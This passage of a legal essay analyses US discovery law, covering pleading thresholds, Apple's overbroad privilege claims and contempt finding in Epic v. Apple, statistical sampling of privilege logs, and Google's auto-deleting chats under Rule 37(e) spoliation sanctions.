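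*Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) confirmed that this standard applies to all federal civil cases. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man whom the government detained in New York after the September 11 attacks, alleged that the attorney general and the FBI director had approved harsh treatment of detainees because of their race, religion or national origin. The Court found, by five votes to four, that he had not alleged enough facts about the officials' motives. Justice Souter, who had written *Twombly*, dissented.

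Evidence of a secret agreement or an official's motive is usually in the defendant's hands, so a plaintiff who alleges either one needs discovery to get the facts that the rule requires before discovery. The rule is easier on plaintiffs with visible injuries. The bakery, for example, has a burnt oven and a fire report, so it can probably make a plausible claim about the valve without the engineer's email. Some courts have also softened the rule. In *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010), the federal appeals court in New York let plaintiffs plead facts on "information and belief" when only the defendant could confirm them.

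A threshold is meant to limit fishing. Without one, a person with no evidence could threaten an expensive search and collect a settlement, as in Cooter and Rubinfeld's model. The request for Intal's files is a hard case because it would have exposed the letter, but the requester had no good reason to demand millions of pages about another drug. A judge who granted it would have had to grant many similar requests that would have led to nothing useful.

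Limiting what an uninformed plaintiff can make the defendant spend would be better than demanding facts the plaintiff cannot have. Asking Fisons who collected reports on theophylline and which files held them would have cost little and required no inside knowledge. Justice Stevens took a similar middle position in his *Twombly* dissent. He would have refused massive discovery on the complaint alone but at least made the phone companies answer the accusation. Cheaper searches also weaken the objection that a request covers millions of pages, since software could now pick out the documents about theophylline without a person reading everything else. The company would still have to pay lawyers to check those documents for privilege before handing them over.

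## Testing privilege claims in Epic v. Apple

Even when a search finds a damaging document, the holder's lawyers can withhold it from the opponent as privileged. The law allows this so that clients can speak frankly to their lawyers. But the opponent can't read the document to check the claim, and the more harmful the document is, the more its holder gains from a doubtful claim. When Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple, Apple claimed privilege over about 57,000 documents. It dropped roughly 42% of those claims after a judge largely rejected its claims over eleven documents.

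### What a log shows

Federal Rule 26(b)(5)(A) requires a party to claim privilege openly and describe what it withholds, usually in a privilege log. The rule can't fully solve this problem, because settling every doubt about the oven engineer's email would require reading the email itself.

The rule prescribes no format, and lawyers commonly use three. Here is how each might cover that email.

| Type of log | What the bakery's lawyer might see | Drawback |
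|---|---|---|
| Document by document | March 3; email; engineer to manager, copy to legal department; request for legal advice regarding valve; attorney-client privilege | Someone has to write every line, and the description may be wrong |
| Metadata | March 3, 4:12 p.m.; email; engineer; manager; legal department; "Valve sticking when hot" | Software copies the fields from the file, so nobody explains why the email is privileged |
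| Categorical | 212 emails between engineering and legal department, January to June, on product safety; attorney-client privilege | The email disappears among 211 others |

The first entry looks the most informative, but it is misleading. The engineer was warning his manager about a defect, and copying a lawyer doesn't turn a warning into a request for legal advice. The cheap metadata entry happens to be more revealing, because the engineer wrote the subject line before anyone was thinking about a lawsuit. (Privilege protects the communication and not the underlying fact, so the engineer would still have to answer a question under oath about whether the valve sticks.)

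### Getting someone neutral to look

If the bakery's lawyer doubts an entry, he can ask for in camera review, in which the judge inspects the document privately. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Supreme Court set a threshold for requests that rely on the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications made to further a crime or fraud. The tax authorities wanted tapes of Church of Scientology meetings and argued that the exception applied. The Court held that a judge may listen to such tapes only after the requester offers evidence that would lead a reasonable person to believe in good faith that listening may show the exception applies. The judge then has discretion and can consider how much material there is and how much it matters to the case.

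The threshold is low, and the requester can meet it with any lawfully obtained evidence that isn't itself privileged. The Court wanted some threshold so that opponents couldn't use judges to search each other's legal files without grounds. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, adopted a similar test for ordinary disputes over whether a document is privileged at all. The requester still needs some reason to doubt a document it hasn't read, and a vague log makes that reason harder to find.

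A judge with thousands of disputed documents can appoint a special master, usually an experienced lawyer or retired judge, to read them at the parties' expense.

Lawyers also claim privilege too often out of caution. A party that hands over a privileged document may lose the privilege, possibly in other lawsuits too, whereas one that wrongly withholds a document can usually produce it later. Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d) reduces the risk of disclosure by letting a judge order that disclosing a document in the lawsuit does not waive privilege in that case or any other federal or state case. With such an order, a party can produce documents faster and take back the ones it released by mistake.

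### Apple's 27% commission

Epic sued Apple in 2020. Apple required apps to sell digital goods through its payment system, typically took a commission of 15% to 30%, and barred apps from directing users to other ways to pay. After a trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled for Apple on most issues but found the bar on directing users unfair under California law. Her injunction of September 10, 2021 required Apple to let developers include "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that led to other payment methods. Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* reprints the injunction and her later findings. Appeals kept the injunction from taking effect until January 17, 2024.

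Apple then allowed links but restricted their design and placement. It also charged a 27% commission on purchases that users made within seven days of following a link. Developers had to pay for card processing too, so a sale through a link could cost them more than Apple's usual 30%. In March 2024 Epic asked the judge to hold Apple in contempt.

At a hearing that began in May 2024, Alex Roman, an Apple vice president of finance, testified that Apple had decided on its new commission rate on January 16, 2024, the day it announced the plan, and had no idea before then what it would charge. Apple's witnesses also attributed the decision to a study by Analysis Group, a consulting firm. The judge came to suspect a "reverse-engineered, litigation-ready justification" and ordered Apple to produce all its documents about complying with the injunction. Apple later pointed out that Epic had not sought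 discovery before this hearing, so without the judge's suspicion, the testimony might have been the only account of the decision.

### Eleven documents and 57,000 claims

Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson, who supervised the production, set a deadline of September 30, 2024 and refused to extend it. By then Apple had reviewed 1.5 million documents and produced about 89,000. It had also claimed privilege over 57,000 documents, more than a third of those that fell within the order. That count includes documents Apple produced with some passages blacked out, so it overstates how many Epic could not see at all.

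Epic gave Hixson eleven documents as examples of what it considered overreaching privilege claims. He found most of those claims unsubstantiated, and Gonzalez Rogers upheld his findings in full on December 31, 2024. Apple offered to review all 57,000 documents again and withdrew about 42.1% of its claims, which would be around 24,000 documents if each claim covered one. Apple said it had done this voluntarily, and the judge replied that it should never have withheld the documents.

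The two companies then hired three special masters to check the remaining claims. By the end of January 2025 (the order misprints the year as 2024, before this review began), the masters had upheld 89.1% of the claims they had decided, rejected 10.1% and overruled 0.8% in part. Apple did much better than it had before Hixson, as expected, because Epic had picked his eleven documents as bad examples and Apple had since dropped many of its weakest claims. But if the same rejection rate held for all of the roughly 33,000 remaining claims, Apple would still have been wrong about some 3,300 more.

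On May 16, 2025, Hixson issued an order in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) that resolved objections to the masters' decisions entry by entry. For several documents, he let Apple black out a single sentence or message and made it produce the rest. A log entry that marks such a document "privileged" is partly right, so a count of right and wrong claims depends on how the reviewer scores these entries.

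### What the documents contradicted

The judge resumed the hearing on February 24, 2025, before the masters had finished, and let Epic choose the first 1,000 documents for priority review. Epic questioned five Apple employees over three days, using records from the time of the decision, and Apple called no witnesses. These contradictions come from the findings reprinted in Apple's petition.

| Testimony in May 2024 | Evidence in February 2025 |
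|---|---|
| Roman said that Apple had no idea what fee it would charge until January 16, 2024 | Apple's Price Committee settled on 27% at a meeting on July 5, 2023 |
| Roman said that Apple had not looked at comparable services to estimate what outside payment processing would cost developers | An internal assessment from February 2023 estimated those costs and put them above the 3% discount |
| Apple employees said that the commission was based on Analysis Group's study | The study dates from January 2024, six months after the committee meeting |

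The July meeting is the strongest evidence, because Apple could not have made a decision in 2023 and still have had no idea in January 2024. The judge acknowledged the technical argument that a decision isn't final until a company makes it final, but found that Apple had already settled the main parts of the plan. The evidence on the study is somewhat weaker, because a presentation for the July meeting mentioned an Analysis Group report. The judge still found that the study played no material part in the decision and called Apple's reliance on it a sham.

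The records also showed why Apple chose a 27% commission. In May 2023, Apple staff had compared two plans. The first had no commission but restricted where links could appear, and staff estimated it could cost Apple between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars in revenue. The second charged 27% with few restrictions on links, and they estimated it would cost tens of millions. Apple combined the second plan's commission with the first plan's restrictions. Phillip Schiller, the executive who had sat through the whole trial, opposed a commission. The chief financial officer wanted one, and Tim Cook decided in favor of it.

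Apple had marked some of this material as privileged. In one email thread from June 2023, an employee wrote that a lower commission "just makes us less money". Every email in the thread carried a privilege label, as did every slide in the presentation that the employees were drafting. An Apple lawyer had asked them to change the label on the slides from "Prepared at the Request of Counsel" to "Prepared at the Request of External Counsel". The judge held that most of the content was a business assessment, and that adding a lawyer's name to a document does not make it privileged. (Google faced a similar complaint about employees who copied lawyers on business messages.)

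In another email, an Apple lawyer sent Cook new wording for the warning that users would see when they followed a link. The email began "Privileged and Confidential" and concerned compliance with a court order, so any privilege log entry for it would have looked valid. But it contained no legal advice. The lawyer was passing on a revision that Cook had requested, and the only substantive comment was that the new wording made the issue clear to customers.

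On April 30, 2025, Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in civil contempt for willfully violating the injunction. She found that Roman had "outright lied under oath" and that Apple had adopted the false testimony by failing to correct it. She also referred Apple and Roman to federal prosecutors for possible criminal contempt charges, but took no position on whether prosecutors should bring them.

### Haste, vendors and broad requests

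Apple argued that it had acted in good faith and made mistakes because it had too little time. It said it had properly instructed its review contractors, Deloitte and Consilio, and that its outside lawyers had given them feedback every week and often every day. Apple also blamed Epic for demanding too many custodians and search terms, and for waiting months after receiving the first log to challenge the privilege claims. It argued that reviewing the documents a second time had been punishment enough.

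The judge answered that lawyers who supervised the contractors so closely should have caught the errors. Above all, she did not believe the errors were honest mistakes, because almost all of them "flow in one direction: toward withholding and redacting". She rejected Apple's attempt to blame Epic, and pointed out that if obeying an order counted as punishment, any party could refuse to comply until it lost.

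The direction of the errors is good evidence that Apple's process favored withholding, but weaker evidence of intent. A careful lawyer with a deadline also withholds when in doubt, because handing over a privileged document may be irreversible. Opponents also have more reason to look for wrongly withheld documents than to report privileged ones they receive by mistake. Apple made at least one error in the other direction when it failed to black out part of an exhibit. It objected only after Schiller had testified about that part at length, and the judge let the testimony stand. Taken together, the labels, the false testimony and Apple's refusal to drop claims until ordered to make a stronger case for deliberate concealment.

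Before the February hearing, Apple had also asked for a Rule 502(d) order so that neither producing the disputed documents nor using them in court would waive its privilege. The judge refused. She had already held that the documents were not privileged, and she noted that a party generally doesn't waive privilege by producing documents under compulsion. She also would not promise that Apple could use privileged documents to support its case without waiving privilege, since a party can't rely on privileged advice while hiding the rest of it. An order like this is most useful before a party starts withholding documents, when it can still make reviewers less cautious about producing them.

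Because Apple abused privilege, it had to pay the full cost of the special masters' review and Epic's legal fees on the issue, up to about mid-May 2025. These payments covered the cost of checking Apple's claims but let Apple keep whatever it had earned during the delay. A privilege claim can therefore be profitable even if it eventually fails. The judge concluded that "delay equaled profits", and Apple's own forecasts suggest that those profits could have been large.

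### The appeals

The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding on December 11, 2025, but reversed part of the remedy because the judge had permanently banned all commissions on purchases through links, while the injunction ruled out only prohibitive ones. Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* reprints the opinion.

Apple also argued that the judge had used the wrong privilege test for documents that mix legal and business advice. The Ninth Circuit asks whether legal advice was *the* primary purpose of a communication. Apple preferred a test from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., under which legal advice need only be *a* primary purpose. The panel declined to choose because the difference matters only in close cases, and it said this wasn't one. Apple had discussed only two documents in any detail in its briefs, both presentations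 on how to respond to the injunction. Each had an early slide about the injunction's terms, but the later slides contained revenue analysis, and Apple had already blacked out the privileged passages. The injunction had prompted the presentations, but that did not make them legal advice. If it did, a company could make almost any business plan privileged by drawing it up in response to a court order.

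The panel also remarked that Apple had withdrawn or lost most of its privilege claims, but whether it had depends on how one counts. The withdrawn claims and the special masters' interim rejections make up about 48% of the total. The share passes half if one also counts documents that Apple conceded fell under Hixson's ruling while still maintaining that they were privileged. With those documents included, the reduction before the masters' review was 55.9%.

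Apple then petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether a court may hold a party in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction that doesn't mention the conduct, and whether the injunction against Apple could protect developers other than Epic. Neither question concerns privilege. The Court agreed in June 2026 to hear the case but limited its review to one legal question, according to iClarified's *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal of App Store Contempt Ruling* (2026). Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order* reports that Apple attacks the "spirit" standard in its main brief.

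AppleInsider reported in September that the US Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, also rejected that standard but took neither company's side (*Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments ahead of Epic Supreme Court judgement*, 2026). In November, 32 states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft backed Epic (Levytam, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, 2026). The Court will hear argument on January 11, 2027 (AppleInsider, *Epic wants Apple punished for following letter but not spirit of the ruling*, 2026). If Apple wins, it may escape the contempt finding, but the rulings that its business documents were not privileged would probably stand.

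### The dispute over log costs

Amendments that the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) sent to Congress took effect on December 1, 2025, and require parties to discuss privilege logs much earlier. The parties' discovery plan must now give their views on "the timing and method for complying with Rule 26(b)(5)(A)". Under a matching change to Rule 16, the judge may include the timing and method in the scheduling order. The amendments apply to new cases, and to pending ones where that is just and practicable.

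The new text prefers no format for privilege logs and leaves the choice to the parties and the judge, so most of the argument that led to it remains unresolved. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group of companies and defense lawyers, had complained to the rulemakers that parties spend heavily on document-by-document logs that opponents barely read, and it favored logs by category. Plaintiffs' lawyers replied that categories would make improper claims harder to detect.

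Both sides have a point, but the withholding party controls much of the cost it complains about. A company that claims privilege over a third of its relevant documents will need a very long log. A sensible compromise would be a metadata log for everything, with written descriptions for the entries an opponent questions, though no format would have made Apple's descriptions true. If Apple and Epic had also agreed to exchange and test a first batch of log entries within weeks, Apple could have corrected its reviewers' instructions before they reviewed the rest of the documents, and it could hardly have complained that Epic objected too late.

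### What a sample can establish about the rest

Courts had checked privilege claims by sampling before. When patients sued Merck over the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx, the company claimed privilege over about 30,000 documents. Judge Eldon Fallon first reviewed them himself. After Merck went to the court of appeals, he appointed Paul Rice, a law professor and expert on privilege, as special master. *In re Vioxx Products Liability Litigation* (2007) sets out Rice's rulings on a sample of roughly 2,000 documents meant to represent the rest. Merck had argued that drug regulation is so pervasive that nearly everything its lawyers touched was legal work. Rice rejected that as a blanket rule, much as the Ninth Circuit later refused to treat Apple's plans as legal advice just because a court order had prompted them.

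Rice's sample was useful mainly because the same kinds of document recurred. If he ruled that an email sent to lawyers and marketing staff at the same time was usually not a request for legal advice, the parties could apply that ruling to thousands of similar emails. Similarly, Epic's eleven documents showed that Apple had used a mistaken standard, so Apple had to apply a better one to the other documents or risk losing again.

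But those eleven documents couldn't show how often Apple was wrong, because Epic had deliberately looked for bad claims. Even if Hixson had rejected all eleven claims in full, they would have been only 0.02% of the 57,000 total. If he had drawn the eleven at random and rejected them all, he could have been 95% confident that more than three-quarters of all the claims were bad.

A larger random sample gives a more useful estimate. Suppose a special master draws 400 of the 57,000 documents at random and rejects 40 of the claims. The true error rate is probably between 7% and 13%, which means roughly 4,000 to 7,400 documents were wrongly withheld. This would justify a second review but wouldn't identify the other bad claims. If the master instead found no errors in a sample of 300, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, with up to 570 documents wrongly withheld.

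A random sample is a poor way to find a few decisive documents. If only five of the 57,000 documents proved when Apple had chosen its commission, a sample of 400 would have about a 3.5% chance of including even one of them. Letting Epic choose 1,000 documents for priority review was a better way to find them, although Epic could choose only as well as the descriptions of the documents allowed.

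## Deleted messages in the Google antitrust cases

A judge who doubts a privilege claim can read the withheld document, which is impossible if the document has been deleted. Epic sued Google in August 2020, on the same day it sued Apple. Google's chat system was then deleting many employees' messages after 24 hours, and it continued to do so for another two and a half years. Three federal judges eventually criticized the practice, but only one let it count against Google at trial.

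### The jeweler who kept the stones

Lawyers often trace the adverse inference to *Armory v. Delamirie*, an English case from 1722. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a jeweler's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice pretended to weigh it, took out the stones and offered the boy three halfpence. The boy refused to sell and got back an empty setting. He sued, but he couldn't prove what the stones were worth. The Chief Justice told the jury to presume the worst against the jeweler and award the value of the best jewels, unless he produced the jewel and showed that it was not of the finest quality.

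In the economic models, a party's silence counts against it for the same reason. A jeweler with a flawed stone would have shown it to the jury to reduce the damages. The presumption was fair because everyone knew that the shop had taken the stones and could still produce them. A party that has lost a document can't produce it even if it would help, so its silence is weaker evidence against it.

American federal courts disagreed about how culpable a party had to be before a court could allow an adverse inference. In *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge Financial* (2002), one side had been slow to retrieve emails from its backup tapes. The federal appeals court in New York held that negligence could be enough, because each party should bear the risk of its own carelessness. Several other appeals courts required bad faith.

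*Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, the New York case that spelled out the duty to suspend routine deletion, shows how the negligence standard worked. Laura Zubulake, a trader, sued the bank for sex discrimination. In 2003 Judge Shira Scheindlin found that UBS had lost backup tapes it should have kept, but she refused an adverse inference because Zubulake couldn't show that the missing emails would have helped her. Scheindlin considered willful destruction enough to show that the material mattered, but required the opponent to prove it after a careless loss. In 2004 she found that UBS employees had willfully deleted relevant emails, and she granted the inference. In 2005 the jury awarded Zubulake about $29 million.

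Large companies can be sued in any federal court, so many had to plan for the strictest standard. They told the rulemakers they were storing huge amounts of useless data in case a judge later called a deletion negligent.

### Rule 37(e) as a series of questions

In 2015 the rulemakers rejected *Residential Funding* for electronic records. Under the current Rule 37(e), a judge has to work through these questions:

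| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the party have a duty to preserve the information because it was in a lawsuit or expected one? | No sanction | Continue |
| Has the information been lost? | No sanction | Continue |
| Did the party take reasonable steps to preserve it? | Continue | No sanction |
| Can more discovery restore or replace it? | Continue | No sanction |
| Did the party intend to deprive its opponent of the information? | Ask about prejudice | The judge may presume that the information was unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case, or enter a default judgment |
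| Did the loss prejudice the opponent? | No sanction | The judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice" |

In the oven case, suppose the manufacturer's server wiped the engineer's email after the bakery's insurer wrote to complain. If the valve supplier has a copy, the bakery gets the email and the rule provides no sanction, even if the manufacturer meant to destroy it. If no copy survives and the manufacturer forgot to switch off automatic deletion, the judge can make it pay the bakery's legal costs on the issue or let the bakery tell the jury about the loss.

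The rule doesn't cover physical evidence, so if the bakery threw away the burnt oven before the manufacturer's expert could examine it, a federal judge in New York could still apply the 2002 negligence standard.

### What a missing file proves

The rulemakers argue in their official note that negligence, even gross negligence, does not logically support the inference that a lost file would have hurt its owner, because carelessly lost information might have favored either side. Suppose a judge starts out thinking that a missing file was as likely to hurt its owner as to help. If a careless purge destroys 10% of harmful files and 10% of helpful ones, the chance that the missing file was harmful stays at 50%. If the owner deliberately deletes 40% of harmful files and 5% of helpful ones, the chance rises to 40/45, or 89%.

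But a judge often can't tell which kind of loss has occurred. Suppose harmful and helpful files are equally common, accidents destroy 10% of both, and owners then deliberately delete a tenth of the remaining harmful files. Then 19% of harmful files and 10% of helpful ones disappear, so the chance that a missing file was harmful is 19/29, or about 66%. The loss alone is therefore some evidence against the owner, though not much. The note partly accounts for this by letting a judge admit evidence about the loss for the jury to weigh with everything else, as long as the judge doesn't instruct the jury to presume anything.

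Intent is hard to prove because the best evidence of it may be among the deleted messages. An employee who writes "delete this before the lawyers see it" will probably delete that message too. Judges therefore rely on circumstances such as when the deletions happened, what the party chose to keep and whether its explanations are credible. In Google's case, they also had some messages in which employees discussed the deletions.

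### Messages that lasted a day

Epic accused Google of illegally protecting its Play Store, the main source of apps for Android phones. Consumers, the dating company Match Group, and the attorneys general of 38 states and the District of Columbia brought similar claims, and Judge James Donato in San Francisco handled all the cases together. *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law re Chat Preservation* (Donato, 2023), issued after a two-day hearing, describes what happened to the chats.

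Google Chat has a "history" setting, which was off by default for all employee chats except one kind of group discussion. With history off, the system permanently deleted one-on-one messages after 24 hours. With it on, one-on-one messages lasted 30 days and group messages 18 months. Donato had no objection to this as an ordinary business policy, but he was concerned about what Google did after Epic sued.

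In September 2020 Google issued a legal hold covering about 360 people. It automatically preserved all their email, and they couldn't override this. Google let each employee decide whether to save chats. The hold notice told them not to use Chat for topics related to the lawsuit, and to turn history on if a conversation strayed into one. The Justice Department's *Memorandum in Support of the United States' Motion for Sanctions Against Google* (2023) points out that turning history on saved only the messages that came afterwards. Even an employee who followed the instruction would therefore lose part of the evidence.

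Many employees didn't follow Google's instruction to save relevant chats. Jamie Rosenberg, a former vice president, kept chat history off for his entire time at Google and did nothing to preserve chats for the case. Asked whether Google's contracts with phone makers, a main subject of the lawsuit, were at issue, he said he wasn't familiar with the details. Tian Lim, who worked on Google Play, thought he had complied by copying messages or putting their substance into other documents. He testified that he was under so many legal holds that it was "impossible to think that way" about each conversation. Google never checked whether anyone was saving relevant chats, which Judge Donato called a "don't ask, don't tell" policy.

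Google had also trained employees to "Communicate with Care". In one exercise, an exhausted employee had drafted an angry email to a team leader, and trainees could choose to have the employee chat "off the record" instead. The answer key marked this option in red as discouraged, with the explanation that it was better than sending the email but still risky, because the other person could copy the chat into a document. According to the slides, the training was not about "hiding stuff". The slides alone are ambiguous evidence, but employees' messages are much clearer. One employee asked whether to turn history off because chats about Google's products were "more likely to come up in court", and another told readers of an unprivileged document to move anything sensitive to chat or a video call.

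The plaintiffs noticed that Google had produced strangely few chats and asked about it in April 2021. Google didn't reveal until October that it had never stopped automatically deleting chats after 24 hours. A year earlier, it had assured the court that it had taken appropriate steps to preserve the evidence. It later claimed that it couldn't change the history setting for individual custodians, but the hearing showed that it could. In February 2023, almost two years after the plaintiffs first asked about the missing chats, Google turned history on for everyone under the hold, by then 383 people, and prevented them from turning it off. Chats had continued to be deleted until then.

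That month, on Donato's order, Google also produced 52,271 more chats. Its search covered preserved chats and deleted ones still in backup files, according to the Justice Department's *The United States' Reply in Support of Its Motion for Sanctions* (2023). Google had compared Chat to an electronic break room, used for coffee invitations and birth announcements, but many of these messages discussed the contracts and commissions at the center of the case. It is impossible to tell from them how much relevant material was lost. If employees turned history off for their most sensitive conversations, the surviving messages are probably milder than the lost ones.

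### Finding intent

The main dispute under Rule 37(e) was over Google's intent. Google had little to argue on most of the rule's other questions. It accepted that its duty to preserve evidence began by August 2020, the deleted chats could not be recovered, and Donato found that it had not taken reasonable steps to preserve them.

Google could point out that its deletion policy was older than the lawsuit, that its notice told employees to save relevant chats, and that some employees, like Lim, seem to have misunderstood rather than schemed. Donato found intent anyway, mainly because of how Google had behaved as a company. It preserved email automatically but not chat, though it easily could have. It had been through countless lawsuits, and its information governance lead knew of no study of what saving the chats would cost. It also did not disclose the practice and then misdescribed it. The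 comparison with email is especially persuasive because Google was preserving evidence from the same people for the same case, but left out the channel they valued for leaving no record.

The judge ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees for the dispute but postponed any other penalty until the end of discovery. He had already refused to end the case in the plaintiffs' favor, and he wrote that the case would "not be decided on the basis of lost Chat communications".

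### The jury's choice

The other plaintiffs settled, and Epic's case went to a jury in November 2023. The trial produced more evidence of concealment, which Donato summarized the following year in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Google's Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law*. Margaret Lam, who worked on Google's revenue-sharing deals with phone makers, had asked to turn history off so that there would be no "trail of us talking about waivers". She testified that Google had let her decide which chats to save and that she had "no idea" which were relevant. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted marking emails as privileged just to show they were confidential. According to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Amicus Brief*, which supported Epic, Donato said that in his decade as a judge he had never seen more serious evidence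 of a party suppressing evidence.

Donato considered a mandatory instruction, which would have required the jury to presume that the deleted chats were unfavorable to Google. He held another hearing without the jury, at which Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, showed little awareness of the problem and had not investigated it. Donato thought a mandatory instruction would have been justified, but he chose a permissive one that let the jury decide whether to draw that inference. He also barred Epic from arguing about Google's conduct before August 2020.

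On December 11, 2023, the jury unanimously found that Google had broken federal and California antitrust law. Nobody can tell how much the chats mattered, since the jury gave no reasons and had also heard 45 witnesses and seen more than 300 documents. The instruction could also have made jurors less willing to believe Google's witnesses when they explained the contracts.

Google objected to the instruction after the trial, and Donato rejected the objection. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict and his injunction on July 31, 2025. Its opinion in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, by McKeown (2025), covers market definition, whether Google was entitled to a trial without a jury, other jury instructions and the injunction. The court left the ruling on the chats in place but did not endorse it.

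### Two judges who didn't need the inference

The federal government brought two cases of its own against Google, one in Washington, D.C., over internet search and one in Virginia over advertising technology. Both involved the same chat system.

In the search case, the government argued that Google had expected litigation since May 2019 and so should have stopped deleting chats more than a year before Epic sued. Google told the Justice Department in writing in November 2019 that its legal hold "suspends auto-deletion", but it was still deleting chats with history turned off more than three years later. The government asked Judge Amit Mehta to presume that the missing chats were unfavorable to Google on the purpose and effect of its contracts, that Google's business justifications were pretexts, and that Google had intended to maintain its monopoly. It also asked him to bar Google from arguing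 that an absence of evidence helped its case. The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' Closing Statement* lists these requests.

Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. He wrote that he was taken aback by how far the company went to avoid creating a paper trail, but he imposed no sanctions because the requested ones would not "move the needle" on liability. He added that this decision "should not be understood as condoning Google's failure to preserve chat evidence", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google* (2025). He also warned that Google might not be so lucky next time.

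The issue came up again on April 17, 2025, when Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolized two advertising technology markets. She wrote that Google's "systemic disregard" of the rules on spoliation and its misuse of privilege "may well be sanctionable", according to California Insider's *Google Violated Antitrust Law With Ad Tech Business, Court Rules*. But she too declined to impose a sanction at that stage, because the surviving evidence was enough to find Google liable.

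| | Epic's app store case | Search case | Advertising technology case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Donato | Mehta | Brinkema |
| Who decided liability | Jury | Judge | Judge |
| Finding of intent to deprive | Yes | No finding | No finding |
| Penalty for the deletions | Legal fees and a permissive inference | None | None |
| Outcome | Google liable | Google liable | Google liable in two of three markets |

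The judges probably differed mainly because a jury decided liability in Donato's case, while Mehta and Brinkema decided it themselves. Donato had to instruct the jury before he knew what it would conclude, so he couldn't wait to see whether the inference was necessary. Mehta and Brinkema could first consider whether the surviving evidence was enough. Once they found that it was, an inference would only have given Google another issue to appeal.

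The judges' approach makes sense if the inference is meant to fill a gap in the evidence, but less sense if it is meant to deter, because a company that would have lost anyway faces no penalty for destroying records. The judges could have ordered Google to pay the cost of uncovering the practice without drawing any inference. Google also won part of each case, though in the search case presumptions about the purpose of its contracts would not obviously have changed that.

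Private plaintiffs have tried to use these criticisms in later lawsuits. On May 30, 2025, advertisers suing Google in New York asked for an adverse inference (MLex's *Advertisers ask US judge to place adverse inference on Google* (2025)). Two weeks later, Google replied that the request came too late and that the advertisers couldn't show that Google had lost anything relevant (MLex's *Google opposes adverse inference in US advertisers' monopolization suit* (2025)). The second argument is hard for any plaintiff to answer, because it requires showing that messages nobody can read were relevant.

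### How rarely courts punish lost evidence

Spoliation motions are uncommon. In 2011 Emery Lee of the Federal Judicial Center searched the dockets of 131,992 civil cases filed in 19 federal districts in 2007 and 2008. He found spoliation motions in 209, or about one in 630. Judges granted a little over a quarter of the motions they decided, and the most common sanction was some form of adverse inference.

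Sanctions look more common in published opinions. A 2010 survey in the *Duke Law Journal*, by Dan Willoughby and colleagues, found 401 cases with motions for sanctions over electronic discovery, and judges had imposed sanctions in 230 of them, or 57%. The two counts covered different kinds of misconduct, but selection probably explains part of the gap, because a judge is more likely to write an opinion when punishing someone than when denying a weak motion. Lee's docket search is the better guide to how often sanctions happen, though it predates the 2015 rule, which made the most severe sanctions harder to get in courts that had accepted negligence as sufficient grounds for them.

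Neither count measures how often parties destroy evidence. Many of Lee's cases ended before the parties exchanged documents, and in others a party may have deleted something without its opponent suspecting it.

### Delaware's lower threshold

Delaware's Court of Chancery, where judges decide many of the largest American corporate disputes without a jury, uses a standard between negligence and intent. Since 2019 its version of Rule 37(e) has allowed the severe sanctions if a party acted "recklessly or with the intent to deprive" its opponent of the information. Recklessness roughly means ignoring an obvious risk. Whatever Google's reason for leaving the 24-hour deletion running, it would be enough under this standard that the company knew employees discussed business on Chat, knew the messages would be deleted and never checked whether anyone saved them.

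The court can also adjust the severity of its sanctions by changing the standard of proof. In January 2025, in a shareholder lawsuit over Facebook's handling of user privacy, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster sanctioned Sheryl Sandberg, the company's former chief operating officer, for deleting emails from a personal account she had used for business. He raised the standard of proof for her defenses from more likely than not to "clear and convincing" evidence. The party responsible for the missing emails then bears more of the uncertainty, and the judge doesn't have to guess what they contained.

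The argument against a recklessness standard is that it revives some of the over-preservation that the 2015 rule was meant to stop, because a company can't easily predict which risks a judge will later call obvious. That concern applies more to decisions about old backup tapes than to Google, which could have complied by changing a setting.

### Whether the threat of sanctions deters deletion

An adverse inference does little to deter the parties with the most to hide. Suppose producing the engineer's email would leave the oven manufacturer with 5% of the disputed money. If the company deletes the email and gets caught, and the jury assumes the worst, it loses at most that 5%, so the extra penalty for getting caught (F in the earlier model) is close to zero. If nobody notices, it may keep far more. The inference does hurt a party whose lost records were mostly harmless, which is another reason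 to reserve it for deliberate deletion.

The other penalties were small for a company of Google's size. Donato made Google pay the legal fees for one set of motions and hearings, in a dispute over a store with a 71% operating profit margin in 2021. Those fees were tiny compared with the $700 million received by the states that settled before trial. A judge can enter judgment against a party that deliberately destroys evidence, but Donato had ruled that out. Few judges would decide a major antitrust case that way while plenty of other evidence survives.

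Google was also far from certain to be caught. The Justice Department had been investigating it since 2019 but, by its own account, began to learn the full extent of the deletions only after Epic and the other plaintiffs filed their motion in October 2022. Google argued that the government could have discovered the deletions earlier from letters to Texas investigators, filings in Epic's case and public help pages. It had a point, because correspondence from another federal investigation had already noted that Google didn't collect chats unless they were "on the record". But Google had also said in writing that its hold suspended automatic deletion, and an opponent shouldn't have to compare several lawsuits to find out that this was false. The Justice Department took more than three years despite being one of the best-resourced litigants in the country, so an ordinary plaintiff might never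 have noticed.

In February 2023, the approaching sanctions led Google to start saving the chats of employees under legal holds in both the app store and search cases. This is good evidence that a company will stop deleting messages once an opponent has discovered the practice and a judge is asking about it. But Google had faced the threat of sanctions from the start, so the change is weak evidence that the threat deters companies beforehand.

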